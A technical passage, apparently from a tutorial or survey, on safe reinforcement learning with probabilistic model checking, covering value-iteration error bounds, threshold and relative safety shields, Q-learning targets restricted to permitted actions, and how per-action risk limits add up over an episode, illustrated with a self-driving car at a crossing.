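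For discounted rewards, the remaining error is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the last change. With γ = 1, as here, this formula gives no bound. Hartmanns and Kaminski write that the tolerance has in general "no formal relation whatsoever" to the final error. In *Sound Value Iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen (2018) tried a small MDP in which the right answer is 0.75. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, both PRISM and Storm returned 0.7248. A tolerance of 10⁻⁸ gave 0.7497, but a user who doesn't already know the answer can't tell how far off either number is.

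Hartmanns and Kaminski add that plain value iteration does get close enough on most models in the literature, which is probably why the problem went unnoticed for so long. But smaller errors matter when the threshold is strict. At λ = 0.9999, underestimating the probabilities by 0.001 blocks every action, even one that is certain to be safe.

### Which way the error goes

Iteration from 0 never overestimates the success probability. If an action's value exceeds λ before the iteration has converged, its true value therefore exceeds λ too, leaving aside rounding and errors in the model. The designer can stop at any time, and the only drawback is that some safe actions stay blocked.

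The equations for minimal risk set the value of bad states to 1 and take the minimum over the actions instead of the maximum. The checker again starts from 0 in all other states and approaches the answer from below, but here an underestimate is dangerous because it makes actions look safer than they are.

Suppose a car has stalled in the middle of an intersection. At each step, another car hits it with probability 0.01, the driver gets it clear with probability 0.04, and nothing changes with probability 0.95. The true risk of a collision is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04) = 20%. Value iteration gives 1% after one round, 1.95% after two and 3.7% after four. If the designer accepts a risk of up to 5% and the checker stops after four rounds, it wrongly passes the action that led to this state.

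The requirement never to collide has the same problem, since its probability is 1 minus the minimal risk. An unfinished calculation makes a reach-avoid requirement stricter than intended and an unlimited avoidance requirement laxer. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use avoidance, and they reject plain value iteration because it gives a lower bound on the minimal risk, while their guarantee needs an upper bound.

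With the ten-step limit of Jansen and colleagues, there is nothing left to converge, since ten rounds give exactly the ten-step risk.

### Bounds from both sides

The remedy is to compute an upper bound as well as a lower one. There are three well-known ways to do it.

Interval iteration runs value iteration twice, once from 0 and once from 1. For the stalled car, the upper value falls from 1 to 0.96, then to 0.922. After four rounds the risk lies between 3.7% and 85%, and the wide gap shows that the estimate is still poor. After six rounds the lower bound is 5.3%, so the risk exceeds a limit of 5% and the checker could stop without computing it more precisely.

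The crossing is harder because its equations have more than one solution. Any common value of V(s0) and V(s1) from 0.999 to 1 satisfies them. The correct solution is the smallest, and iteration from 0 converges to it. But if both values start at 1, "wait" in either state gives a weighted average of 1 and 1, so the upper bound stays at 1.

The car can stay in s0 and s1 forever by waiting, so together they form an end component. Before it starts, the checker has to merge the two states into one and keep only the actions that lead out, "go from s0" and "go from s1". Both bounds then reach 0.999 in the first round. Merging takes extra memory because it changes the structure of the model. To compute minimal risk, the checker only has to search the graph for states from which the agent can avoid danger for certain, which Hartmanns and Kaminski describe as the less memory-intensive step.

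Interval iteration can also be slow. On the MDP where PRISM and Storm had returned 0.7248, it gave the right answer in both programs, but only after about 300,000 rounds.

Quatmann and Katoen's method, sound value iteration, computes its bounds from two probabilities for each undecided state. After k rounds, x is the probability that the event (reaching the goal, or crashing) happens within k steps, and y is the probability that the outcome is still open after k steps. Let m be the highest true probability of the event among all undecided states. In the state where it occurs, m is at most x + y · m, because if the outcome is still open after step k, the probability of the event from there is at most m. Rearranging gives m ≤ x / (1 − y) for that state, so the largest value of x / (1 − y) over the undecided states is an upper bound on the true probabilities. The smallest value is a lower bound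 by the same argument.

For the stalled car, one round gives x = 0.01 and y = 0.95, and the ratio x / (1 − y) = 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2 is already the exact risk. In one of Quatmann and Katoen's examples, the starting state has x = 0.00003 and y = 0.99996 after three rounds. Plain value iteration would return 0.00003, but the ratio is 0.75 in every undecided state, which is correct. The method needs more bookkeeping when states have several actions, because the best policy for the first k steps may not be the best one overall. For maximum probabilities, it still requires removing end components. On their benchmarks, it was about 20% faster than interval iteration on average.

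Optimistic value iteration, from Hartmanns and Kaminski, runs ordinary value iteration and then guesses an upper bound for each state by adding a little to its value. It runs one more round on these guesses, and if no value rises, they are valid upper bounds for every state. Suppose the iteration for the stalled car has reached 0.10 and the guess is 0.12. One more round gives 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.12 = 0.124, which is higher than 0.12, so the guess fails and the iteration continues. When the iteration has reached 0.19 and the guess is 0.21, one more round gives 0.2095. This is lower than 0.21, so the true risk is at most 0.21.

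This method needs no merging on most models, and it usually took less than 50% more time than plain value iteration on Hartmanns and Kaminski's benchmarks. It isn't guaranteed to finish, though it did on all the models they tried. The crossing is a model on which it can run forever. As long as V(s0) is below V(s1), adding the same small amount to both leaves the guess for s0 below the guess for s1. Another round of waiting then raises the guess for s0, so the check fails. With exact arithmetic, this repeats forever unless the checker merges the two states first.

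Hartmanns and Kaminski stop when the bounds are close together in the initial state, but the bounds may still be far apart in other states. A test of actions needs bounds that are close, or at least on the same side of the threshold λ, in every state the agent may visit. Interval iteration and optimistic value iteration return the midpoint between the two bounds, which may be slightly too high or too low. A cautious designer would therefore compare the lower bound with λ when testing a success probability, and the upper bound when testing a risk.

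### Solving the equations exactly

One can also hand the whole problem to a linear program, which finds the smallest sum of unknowns that satisfies a list of linear inequalities. There is one unknown per state and one inequality per state-action pair:

Minimise Σ V(s), subject to V(s) ≥ Σ Pr(s′ | s,a) · V(s′) for every pair (s,a)

Goal states again have the value 1 and bad states 0. For the crossing, "go" requires V(s0) ≥ 0.9 and V(s1) ≥ 0.999. "Wait" in s0 requires V(s0) ≥ 0.5 · V(s0) + 0.5 · V(s1), which simplifies to V(s0) ≥ V(s1). The constraint for "wait" in s1 simplifies to V(s1) ≥ V(s0), so the two values are equal and at least 0.999. Minimising makes them exactly 0.999. End components cause no problem because the minimisation selects the smallest solution.

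Linear programming is the better method in theory. A linear program takes polynomial time to solve, as *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2020) points out, whereas value iteration may need exponentially many rounds in the worst case. Bouton and colleagues call value iteration polynomial in the number of states and actions, but this is true only of the time each round takes.

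In practice, value iteration usually does better than linear programming. *Value Iteration for Long-run Average Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (2017) reports a large advantage on problems of this kind in tools such as PRISM. For the driving model, the linear program would have about 23 million unknowns and 94 million inequalities. Its result is exact only if the solver uses exact fractions, which take far more time than rounded numbers.

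Another option, policy iteration, starts with some policy, computes its success probability in every state by solving ordinary linear equations, switches to any better actions, and repeats. In the crossing example, if the policy starts with "go" in both states, policy iteration makes only one switch, to "wait" in s0. In *The revised practitioner’s guide to MDP model checking algorithms* (2026), Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues compared all these methods using two model checkers and three sets of benchmarks. They recommend value iteration, optionally the optimistic version, as a sensible default, and other methods in specific settings.

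### Waiting forever

In the finished table for the crossing, "wait" in s1 has a success probability of 0.999, the same as "go", because the car can still go after waiting once more. A car that waits in both states therefore chooses an action with the highest success probability at every step, but has probability 0 of arriving.

When the agent has permitted actions, its reward should normally make it move. But the fallback policy has no reward, and Bouton and colleagues give no rule for breaking ties between actions with the same P_S. With λ = 0.99, the finished table permits an action in each state, so the fallback is never used. With λ = 0.9999, no action is permitted in either state, so the fallback always controls the car, and whether the car ever crosses depends on how the program happens to break the tie.

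A programmer may not notice this at first, because stopping the iteration early hides it. After four rounds, "go" in s1 has 0.999 and "wait" has 0.991575, so "go" ranks first. The gap halves every round, and after about fifty rounds it is too small for ordinary floating-point numbers, so rounding determines which action ranks first. Merging the end component, as interval iteration requires, produces the exact tie immediately, so a more accurate calculation makes the car more likely to get stuck.

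The tie-breaking rule has to make sure that the car makes progress. One that works looks only at the best actions in each state and counts backwards from the goal:

1. Give every goal state rank 0.
2. Find the unranked states with a best action that may lead to a ranked state. Give them the next rank, and make that action the fallback.
3. Repeat until no new state gets a rank.

In s1, "go" may lead directly to the goal, so s1 gets rank 1 with "go". In s0, the only best action is "wait", which may lead to s1, so s0 gets rank 2 with "wait". The rule works because every ranked state has some chance of moving to a lower rank. The car therefore can't keep moving among the ordinary states forever, and will end up either at the goal or in a state from which it can't reach the goal. Since it only takes best actions, its probability of ending up at the goal is V(s).

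It takes less computation to remember the first action that reached the best value so far and replace it only when another becomes strictly better. At the crossing, this also gives "wait" in s0 and "go" in s1, as long as rounding doesn't push the value of "wait" in s1 above 0.999.

A designer can also deliberately break the tie the other way. In the experiments with both a car and a pedestrian, Bouton and colleagues have the car brake hard when no action is permitted, and they describe hard braking as always safe in that scenario. This is reasonable where a stopped car is out of danger, but the car no longer tries to reach the goal in those states.

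Checking the fallback policy before using it is worthwhile whatever the rule. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this in Storm by extracting the policy, fixing its actions in the model, and running the checker again on the resulting model. For a fallback that always waits, the result would be 0 instead of 0.999. The paper also mentions that the policies Storm computes contain arbitrary choices. In its example, these choices only make a policy hard to summarise, but they might matter more at a crosswalk.

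### Time, memory and tools

In each round, the checker goes through every state-action pair and all of its possible next states. The driving model has 94 million pairs and nine combinations of random movements, so each round takes more than 800 million multiplications. The checker needs at least as many rounds as a crossing has steps, and often many more. Within a round, the calculations for different pairs are independent, so many processors can share the work.

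Storing V takes one number per state, or just under 200 megabytes for the driving model. Storing the transition probabilities explicitly would take about 10 gigabytes, so it may be better to recompute them from the driving rules when needed. The standard method keeps an old and a new copy of the values. The Gauss-Seidel variant overwrites each value as soon as the new one is available, which saves a copy and often speeds up convergence. Interval iteration also stores the upper bounds.

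Building the list of states can take longer than the arithmetic. Hartmanns and Kaminski found that it usually took most of the time when computing probabilities, and that several models ran out of memory before value iteration had taken even a second. For that reason, Storm can also store a model as a decision diagram, a compressed graph that exploits regularities. Volk and colleagues model a children's board game with about 22,500 states and 45,000 transitions, and the diagram for the transitions has only 946 nodes. Storm can also merge states that behave identically, which removed 95% of the states in this game. A model of traffic on a grid may be less regular than a board game, so it may not shrink as much.

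PRISM and Storm both read models in the PRISM language. The crossing looks like this:

```
mdp

module crossing
  s : [0..3] init 0;  // 0 pedestrian, 1 clear, 2 across, 3 crash
  [go]   s=0 -> 0.9:(s'=2) + 0.1:(s'=3);
  [wait] s=0 -> 0.5:(s'=0) + 0.5:(s'=1);
  [go]   s=1 -> 0.999:(s'=2) + 0.001:(s'=3);
  [wait] s=1 -> 0.7:(s'=1) + 0.3:(s'=0);
  [stay] s>=2 -> true;
endmodule

label "goal" = s=2;
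label "collision" = s=3;
```

The line with `stay` makes the goal and crash states absorbing. The query is `Pmax=? [ !"collision" U "goal" ]`, where `!` means "not".

The answer is V(s), usually for every state at once. To get the table of P_S(s,a), the designer applies the equation from the beginning of this section once more to each state-action pair. Jansen and colleagues avoid this step by building their model so that each of Pac-Man's moves leads with certainty to a state in which it is a ghost's turn. The minimal risk in that state is therefore also the minimal risk of the move.

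Users can choose the method and the tolerance in Storm; the tolerance is 10⁻⁶ by default. For the board game, Storm computes a maximum probability of winning of 0.6314. When Volk and colleagues loosen the tolerance to 0.1, it returns 0.5815, which is too low, as expected from iteration from below. For a threshold as strict as 0.9999, a method with proven bounds seems worth the extra time, particularly since the calculation happens before training and doesn't involve λ. A designer can compute the table once and use it to try as many thresholds as necessary.

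## Choosing the permitted actions and training the agent

Once the table of success probabilities is complete, the designer decides which of them are high enough. Bouton and colleagues permit an action if P_S(s,a) > λ, with the same λ in every state, and use the fallback policy in states where no action meets this condition. They describe λ as the minimum probability of success that the user wants.

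At the crossing, "go" has a success probability of 0.9 while a pedestrian is present (s0), and the other three entries are all 0.999. Raising λ removes the actions in two jumps:

| λ | Permitted in s0 (pedestrian) | Permitted in s1 (clear) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | go, wait | go, wait |
| 0.99 | wait | go, wait |
| 0.9999 | none | none |

With λ = 0.85, the car is allowed to drive at the pedestrian. If its only reward is 1 for arriving, it learns to drive at the pedestrian with γ = 0.9 but not with γ = 0.95. With λ = 0.99, the discount factor no longer matters in s0, because "go" is unavailable. With λ = 0.9999, training has no effect on the car's behaviour, because the fallback policy always acts.

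The permitted sets change only when λ moves past a value in the table. Every λ from 0.9 to just below 0.999 gives the same sets, so the designer of this crossing has only three options. The driving model has about 94 million entries and therefore many more options, but the designer can still count the states in which no action passes for each candidate λ. If these include the states the car is usually in, λ is too strict to leave the agent anything to learn.

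### Comparing each action with the safest one

Jansen and colleagues compare the actions in a state with each other. Their rule uses the minimal risk of each action and a number δ between 0 and 1. An action passes if

δ · (its minimal risk) ≤ (the lowest minimal risk of any action in that state)

A higher δ is stricter. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one, and with δ = 0.1, up to ten times as risky. At δ = 1 only the safest actions are permitted, and at δ = 0 all actions are. The safest action is always permitted, so the agent has at least one action to choose from.

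To apply this rule to the crossing, suppose first that failing to get across also counts as a violation, so the risk of an action is 1 − P_S. In s0, the risk is 0.1 for "go" and 0.001 for "wait". "Go" passes only if δ × 0.1 ≤ 0.001, so δ must be at most 0.01. To permit it, the designer would have to accept a hundred times the lowest risk. In s1, both actions have a risk of 0.001, so both pass at any δ.

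But Jansen and colleagues use an avoidance requirement. The car can avoid hitting anyone by waiting forever, so "wait" has a minimal risk of 0 in both states. In s1, "go" still has a risk of 0.001, and δ × 0.001 ≤ 0 is true only for δ = 0. With any larger δ, the car never crosses, even when the crosswalk is clear. With δ = 0, it may also drive at the pedestrian. The same problem arises in every state with a riskless action, because any positive δ then rules out all the risky ones. Heck and colleagues encountered this in their experiments, where all the test models start in a state with a minimal risk of 0 and the rule permitted no risky choice at any δ they could have picked.

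An additive margin avoids the problem by letting an action pass if its risk exceeds the lowest risk in the state by at most a fixed amount m. With m = 0.01, "go" passes in s1, where it adds 0.001, and fails in s0, where it adds 0.1. The permitted actions are the same as with λ = 0.99. In any state with a riskless action, the margin limits the risk to m.

Heck and colleagues also tested an additive rule, and on many of their models it acted either like no shield or like one that permits only the safest actions. In a power-management task, it blocked none of the actions chosen by a greedy agent, one that pursues reward and disregards safety. On a small grid with slippery cells and a pit, it allowed 2% of the greedy agent's actions at two of the three safety limits they tried, no more than the strictest shield did. They call its parameter δ hard to tune, which seems right because one value has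 to suit states with very different risks and doesn't correspond to any level of safety that a designer could state in advance.

### When a fixed or a relative threshold suits

The argument for relative thresholds rests on states where every option is bad. Suppose two ghosts are closing in on Pac-Man, and his exits carry risks of 40% and 45%. A fixed limit of 5% rejects both, and the fallback policy takes the 40% exit even if all the remaining dots are behind the other one. A relative rule with δ = 0.5 permits both and lets the agent choose. Jansen and colleagues argue that safety is a matter of degree when opponents are random, so the test should adapt to the state.

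However, a relative rule allows the most additional risk where the danger is already greatest. With δ = 0.5, the agent may take up to twice the lowest available risk, which is 0.002% if the lowest is 0.001%, but 80% if the lowest is 40%. Jansen and colleagues let δ vary from state to state, so a designer can set it to 1 where the lowest risk is high, which leaves only the safest actions.

A fixed threshold suits tasks like the left turn, where somebody can justify a level of risk and most states have an action that meets it. A relative one suits tasks like Pac-Man with several ghosts, where no useful level is attainable everywhere and riskless actions are rare. (Whether either rule limits the risk of a whole run is the subject of the next section.)

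Jansen and colleagues consider a much stricter test, which computes the risk of an action as if all later decisions will be the worst possible. At the crossing, with a limit of 1%, only "go" in s1 passes, which leaves no permitted action in s0. "Wait" fails in both states because a car that waits might later drive at a pedestrian, with a risk of 10%. An action that passes this test is safe whatever the agent does afterwards, but Jansen and colleagues warn that the test can leave the agent with no actions and may restrict it too much.

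### Loosening the test when learning stalls

If the agent stops making progress, Jansen and colleagues lower δ by a small amount ε, which permits more actions, and restore the old value as soon as progress resumes. They call this iterative weakening. It needs no new model checking because the risks are already in the table. They argue that accepting a small risk now may let the agent explore efficiently and reduce the risk in the long run. Pac-Man, for instance, is exposed to the ghosts until it has eaten all the dots.

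Weakening the test doesn't help the car at the crossing under the avoidance requirement, because no δ above 0 lets it go. Agents also often stall because their surroundings are dangerous, so a rule that responds to stalling can weaken the test when it is most needed, such as when a car has been waiting a long time at a crosswalk full of people.

Stalled learning may also mean that the test is too lenient. *Learning to Recharge* (2023) trains a drone to cover an area and recharge its battery, and compares several action masks, which are lists of the actions available in each state. With the strictest mask, the drone never crashed in training. With a weaker one, it still crashed in 5–10% of the tasks after 120 million steps. With an even weaker one, it crashed 10–20% of the time and never completed a task, and without any mask it got stuck in poor behaviour. These results come from three training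 runs per mask. The strict mask may have helped by removing mostly useless actions, which left the agent with fewer to explore. It is worth checking whether the agent needs any of the blocked actions before loosening a threshold.

### Making unsafe actions less likely

All of these rules have a sharp cut-off. With λ = 0.99, an action with a success probability of 0.9901 is available and one with 0.9899 is not, although the difference may be smaller than the error in the model.

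Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, replace the cut-off with a gradual adjustment. Their agent has a policy π that gives each action a probability. They multiply this by the probability that the action is safe, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

π⁺(a|s) = π(a|s) · P(safe|s,a) / Σ π(b|s) · P(safe|s,b)

The sum runs over all actions b. In their example, a car will accelerate with probability 0.5. An obstacle is in front of the car with probability 0.8, and if it is there, accelerating would cause a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. If all the other actions were completely safe, the adjustment would reduce the probability of accelerating from 0.5 to 0.14 / 0.64, or about 0.22.

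Yang and colleagues prove that the adjusted policy is at least as safe as the original one in every state, but the improvement can be tiny. If a car at the crossing chooses "go" and "wait" equally often in s0, and P_S serves as the probability of safety, the adjustment lowers the probability of "go" from 50% to 47%, so the car still drives at the pedestrian almost half the time. The formula removes an action completely only if it is certain to be unsafe.

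During training, Yang and colleagues add a safety loss, −log P(safe|s), to the quantity the agent minimises, where P(safe|s) is the probability that the adjusted policy picks a safe action in state s. A weight α sets how much this loss counts relative to the reward, and the best values in their experiments were mostly between 0.1 and 1. The agent can learn to avoid dangerous actions without taking them, because the loss includes the safety of every action in the state.

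The experiments used two simple grid games and a car-racing game. With perfect sensors, the method caused about 26% fewer violations than a shield that rejects unsafe actions outright, and earned about 5% more reward. But that shield relied on sensor readings around the agent, which don't capture the racing car's inertia, and in that game it led to 18% more violations than having no shield. A model checker whose states include the car's speed would not have this weakness. The result therefore favours gradual adjustment when information about safety is incomplete, but it is weak evidence of how gradual adjustment compares with a test on P_S. Gradual adjustment also lacks the limit that the threshold sets for every action.

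### Exploring within the permitted set

With a threshold in place, only a small change to Q-learning is necessary. At every step, the agent of Bouton and colleagues does the following:

1. If no action is permitted in the present state, it takes the fallback action.
2. Otherwise, with probability ε, it takes a random permitted action.
3. In all other cases, it takes the permitted action with the highest Q(s,a).

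The threshold restricts an untrained car as much as a trained one, even though the untrained car's Q-values are meaningless. At the crossing with λ = 0.99, the untrained car can explore both actions in s1 but can only wait in s0. Bouton and colleagues use the same rule after training, without the random actions.

In the intersection paper, a small network with three layers of 32 nodes stores the Q-values. For the scenario with one other car, its input is twelve numbers: the position, heading and speed of each car, and four numbers for the other car's route. The agent saves each step as a record (s, a, r, s′) of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. It then trains on saved records, more often choosing those where its estimate was far off (prioritised experience replay). Training took one million steps.

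### Which actions belong in the learning target

The standard Q-learning update uses the target r + γ · max Q(s′,a′), where the maximum is over all actions in s′, including those that the test would block. The agent then values s′ as if it could take the blocked actions.

Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, show that if the restriction applies only after training, when the agent picks its actions, the agent can stay safe but earn a lower return than another safe path would give. In their example, the agent first chooses between two paths. The upper path later forks into a branch that goes through an unsafe state and has a return of 3, and a safe branch with a return of 1. The lower path is safe and has a return of 2. Ordinary Q-learning gives the upper path a value of 3, so the agent takes it. At the fork, the restriction blocks the unsafe branch, and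 the agent gets 1 instead of the 2 it would have got on the lower path.

Their remedy is to take the maximum over the permitted actions only:

target = r + γ · max Q(s′,a′), over all a′ permitted in s′

Now the upper path has a value of 1, and the agent takes the lower one. Kalweit and colleagues prove that a related algorithm, policy iteration with the same restriction, finds the best fixed policy within the constraints. The restriction also speeds up learning. In larger versions of the example, with up to ten tempting but unsafe branches, it reduced the samples needed by 25% to 90%.

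In this example, the agent has learned from experience that the unsafe branch is worth 3. The correction is still needed if the test already applies during training, because the blocked actions have Q-values even though the agent never tries them. In a table that starts at 0, an untried action keeps the value 0. If the reward is a small penalty for every step, 0 is higher than the value of any action the agent has tried. A neural network estimates the value from similar cases. Suppose the best permitted action in s′ is worth 0.7 and the network's estimate for a blocked one is 0.9. The standard target uses 0.9. No experience will correct this estimate, and it raises the values of all the states that lead to s′.

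Bouton and colleagues state the target only in its general form, with the maximum over all actions. Anyone who reimplements their method should restrict the maximum to permitted actions. If no action is permitted in the next state s′, the fallback policy will act there, so Q(s′,a′) for the fallback action a′ should replace the maximum.

### Offering a list or replacing the choice

In these algorithms, the agent chooses from a list of permitted actions. Alshiekh and colleagues also described replacing an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it, which affects training differently. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compares both methods for shields that rule out violations completely. The replacement can be a random safe action or one chosen by a failsafe controller. A third method, projection, substitutes the safe action closest to the agent's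 choice. This works for a steering angle, but many sets of discrete actions have no natural measure of how close two actions are.

Listing the permitted actions requires testing every action in the state, while replacing unsafe actions requires testing only the proposed one. This difference hardly matters for a car with four accelerations and a precomputed table, but it can matter a lot if the program has to compute each action's safety while the agent is running. Krasowski and colleagues note that a failsafe controller may then be the only feasible option.

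The two methods also produce different records. With a list, the action in the record is always the one that the agent chose and carried out. With a replacement, there are two actions, and the training program has to decide which to save. Suppose the car proposes "go" in s0, the shield substitutes "wait", and the pedestrian leaves:

- If the record contains "go", the agent learns that proposing "go" in front of a pedestrian leads to a clear crosswalk. This is true as long as the shield is there.
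- If the record contains "wait", it describes what happened, but the agent learns nothing about "go" and may keep proposing it.
- If the record contains "go" with a penalty subtracted from the reward, the agent learns to stop proposing it.
- The program can also save two records, one for "wait" with the true reward and one for "go" with the penalty.

Q-learning can learn from a recorded "wait" even if the agent proposed a different action, because its update doesn't depend on why the agent took an action. Policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust a policy's action probabilities, usually assume that the recorded actions came from that policy. Yang and colleagues point out that a shield that rejects actions breaks this assumption, so training may settle on a worse policy even with perfect information about safety. Their method avoids this problem by computing the update from the adjusted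 policy π⁺.

Krasowski and colleagues tested the methods on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor, and every method was safe. Replacement performed best on average over five learning algorithms, and subtracting a penalty whenever the shield intervened improved training further. Results may differ for a car with four separate accelerations. For such a car, a list of permitted actions seems simpler because the records need no correction.

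### What the agent never learns

The test keeps the agent out of some regions of the state space, so its Q-values there will not be accurate, as Bouton and colleagues acknowledge. They still consider the policy reliable because the fallback policy, which uses P_S instead of Q, takes over where no action is permitted.

This covers only some of the unfamiliar states. Suppose an action has a success probability of 0.98 because it ends in a crash 2% of the time and otherwise leads to a perfectly safe state. With λ = 0.99, the agent never takes this action, so it never reaches the safe state if there is no other way to get there. If another driver's unexpected behaviour later puts the car in that state, all its actions may be permitted, and the agent will choose among them using Q-values that are only guesses. Each of those actions has passed the test, so the likely result is a slow or clumsy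 crossing.

Removing the test after training is much more dangerous. Jansen and colleagues say that the shield guides the agent towards safety while it is in use, and there is little reason to expect the agent to behave safely afterwards. The car in the scene-decomposition paper trains without a collision penalty. Its network has learned from many crossings that driving forward brings the reward sooner, and its training included hardly any collisions with pedestrians. If the car could choose "go" in front of a pedestrian, the network would probably give that action a high value.

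An agent can learn about blocked actions without carrying them out. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* describes an "informed" shield, which sends the agent a negative reward for every blocked action as soon as the agent enters a state. The agent then learns low values for these actions while following a safe path. The shield was designed for deep Q-learning agents in a game of snake, including one whose rewards encourage it to take risks to cut off its opponent. In *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Seurin, Preux and Pietquin (2019) add a safety loss for forbidden actions to the error that deep Q-learning minimises. In their experiments, the agent ran into its constraints less often during training and approached the best policy sooner.

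Both methods make the agent less dependent on the test, but its neural network learns about blocked actions only approximately, with no stated limit on how often it will be wrong. Removing the test would also gain the driving agent little, because looking up four numbers in a table takes almost no time.

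## What the threshold guarantees over a whole episode

Bouton and colleagues write that the trained policy is "guaranteed to satisfy the LTL formula with a user-defined confidence level", and that the same guarantee holds during training. In their intersection example, λ is 0.9999, so fewer than one run in 10,000 should fail.

The threshold selects individual actions, and a policy made up entirely of permitted actions can still fail the requirement, because P_S assumes the best possible continuation whereas the agent follows its Q-values. The paper nevertheless describes the method as first finding the policies that satisfy the requirement and then looking among them for the one with the highest reward, on the grounds that the agent takes only actions that pass the test and follows the fallback policy where none does.

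The guarantee holds for an agent that takes one permitted action and then follows the fallback policy for the rest of the episode. If the agent keeps choosing its own actions, it faces a new test at every step, and none of these tests includes the risk from its earlier actions.

### A hundred crossings in a row

Suppose a car has to get through 100 crossings. At each one it can go slowly, which carries no risk, or quickly, which ends in a crash with probability 0.01. The threshold λ is 0.98. After a quick crossing, the car could take all the remaining ones slowly, so the quick action has a success probability of 0.99 at every crossing and always passes the safety test. A car that always goes quickly gets through all 100 crossings with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37.

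The fallback policy never takes over, because both actions pass at every crossing. The car is in the same state at crossing 60 whether it took the previous 59 quickly or slowly, so the table of P_S gives the same values in both cases.

An agent that learns from rewards may well drive like this. Suppose a quick crossing takes one step and a slow one takes three, the only reward is 1 for finishing, and γ is 0.99. Each quick crossing multiplies the expected return by 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.980, and each slow one by 0.99^3 ≈ 0.970, so the best policy among the permitted actions is to go quickly all 100 times. The claim also fails during training, because a car that picks between the two actions at random finishes with probability 0.995^100, or about 0.61.

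Choosing a different λ doesn't solve the problem. Any λ below 0.99 permits all the quick actions, and any λ from 0.99 upwards blocks them all. If the designer accepts a 2% risk for the whole run, the car could make two quick crossings, with a total risk of 1.99%, but no λ permits exactly two.

Jansen and colleagues concede that, under their own relative rule, a sequence of bad choices may lead to a violation with high probability.

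Heck and colleagues illustrate this with a run of three stages. The last stage carries an unavoidable 10% risk, and in each of the first two the agent may accept another 10% risk. The minimal total risk at the start is 10%, and accepting one optional risk raises the total to 19%. With δ = 0.5, both optional risks pass the test, and an agent that accepts both has a total risk of 27.1%. With 20 optional risks instead of two, the total would be 89%.

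### Adding up the extra risk

To find out what the agent's choices do to the risk of a whole run, one can split that risk into contributions from single actions. Let R(s) be the minimal risk from state s, and R(s,a) the minimal risk after taking action a there:

R(s,a) = Σ Pr(s′ | s,a) · R(s′)

The extra risk of an action is the amount by which it exceeds the safest choice in that state:

e(s,a) = R(s,a) − R(s)

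An action's extra risk is 0 if it is the safest action and positive if it is riskier. At the crossings, R(s) is 0 everywhere until the car crashes, so a slow crossing has an extra risk of 0 and a quick one has an extra risk of 0.01.

R(s,a) is also the average minimal risk of the next state. So on average, each step changes the minimal risk from R(s) to R(s) + e(s,a). Adding up the changes over T steps gives

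E[R(s_T)] = R(s₀) + E[e(s₀,a₀) + e(s₁,a₁) + … + e(s_{T−1},a_{T−1})]

where E stands for the average over all possible runs. A car that has crashed stays in a bad state, where R is 1, and R is never negative elsewhere. The probability of a crash within T steps is therefore at most E[R(s_T)]. Since this is true for every T, it follows that

Pr(violation) ≤ R(s₀) + E[sum of all extra risks in the run]

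For an unlimited run in a finite model, the two sides are equal. They could differ only if some cars survived forever while their minimal risk stayed above 0. But the minimal risk is the lowest possible probability of a crash, so a car that keeps returning to states where this risk is positive will eventually crash with probability 1.

The hundred crossings confirm this. A car that always goes quickly makes 63.4 quick crossings on average before it crashes or finishes. Each adds 0.01, so the total is 0.634, which equals 1 − 0.99^100.

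### The bound for N decisions

If a rule limits the extra risk of each action, the sum gives a bound for a run in which the agent makes N decisions. The fallback policy adds no extra risk, so N only needs to count the decisions that the agent makes itself. For an avoidance requirement, the three rules from the previous section lead to these bounds:

| Rule | An action passes if | Highest possible risk after N decisions |
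|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold λ | R(s,a) < 1 − λ | 1 − λ^N · (1 − R(s₀)) |
| Additive margin m | R(s,a) ≤ R(s) + m | R(s₀) + N · m |
| Relative rule with δ | R(s,a) ≤ R(s) / δ | R(s₀) / δ^N |

The first bound holds because each permitted action leaves the car with a probability of staying safe that is greater than λ, and therefore greater than λ times its probability before the action. With λ = 0.98 and 100 decisions, the risk could be as high as 87%. The quick crossings reach only 63% because each carries a 1% risk, although the test would permit almost 2%.

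Under the additive margin, the bound on risk grows linearly with each decision. With m = 0.01, it reaches 100% after 100 decisions and is then useless. Under the relative rule, the possible risk grows exponentially. With δ = 0.5, a minimal risk of 0.001% at the start could become about 1% after ten decisions. If the minimal risk at the start is 0, the bound stays at 0 because the rule then blocks every risky action.

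A designer can also start from a risk limit and use the bound to choose λ. To keep the risk of 100 decisions below 2%, λ has to be about 0.9998. This guarantee is valid, but it blocks all the quick crossings, including the two that the car could make within the risk limit. A car that decides ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions in an hour, and keeping the risk for that hour below 2% requires a λ of about 0.9999994. Such a threshold is meaningful only if errors from the grid and from value iteration are smaller than one in a million.

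### Why arriving is different

For a reach-avoid requirement, the corresponding quantity is the shortfall of an action, V(s) − P_S(s,a), where V(s) is the highest success probability from state s. The same addition gives

E[V(s_T)] = V(s₀) − E[sum of all shortfalls in the first T steps]

Cars that have arrived contribute 1 to the average on the left, and cars that have failed contribute 0. Cars still on the road contribute V(s), even if they will never arrive. The average can therefore be higher than the probability of having arrived, and the sum gives only an upper bound:

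Pr(reaching the goal) ≤ V(s₀) − E[sum of all shortfalls]

A guarantee needs a lower bound on the probability of arriving, but this is an upper bound. A car that waits forever has no shortfall at any step, so its upper bound stays at V(s₀) even though its probability of arriving is 0.

If every run ends, either at the goal or in a state from which the car can no longer reach it, no car is left on the road, so the two sides are equal and the sum gives the exact success probability. In the left turn, with λ = 0.9999, each decision lowers the success probability by less than 0.0001, and the trained car took about 28 steps on average. As long as every run ends and the model is exact, up to 0.28% of runs can fail, which is low but 28 times the 0.01% one might infer from the threshold.

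### When the simple test is enough

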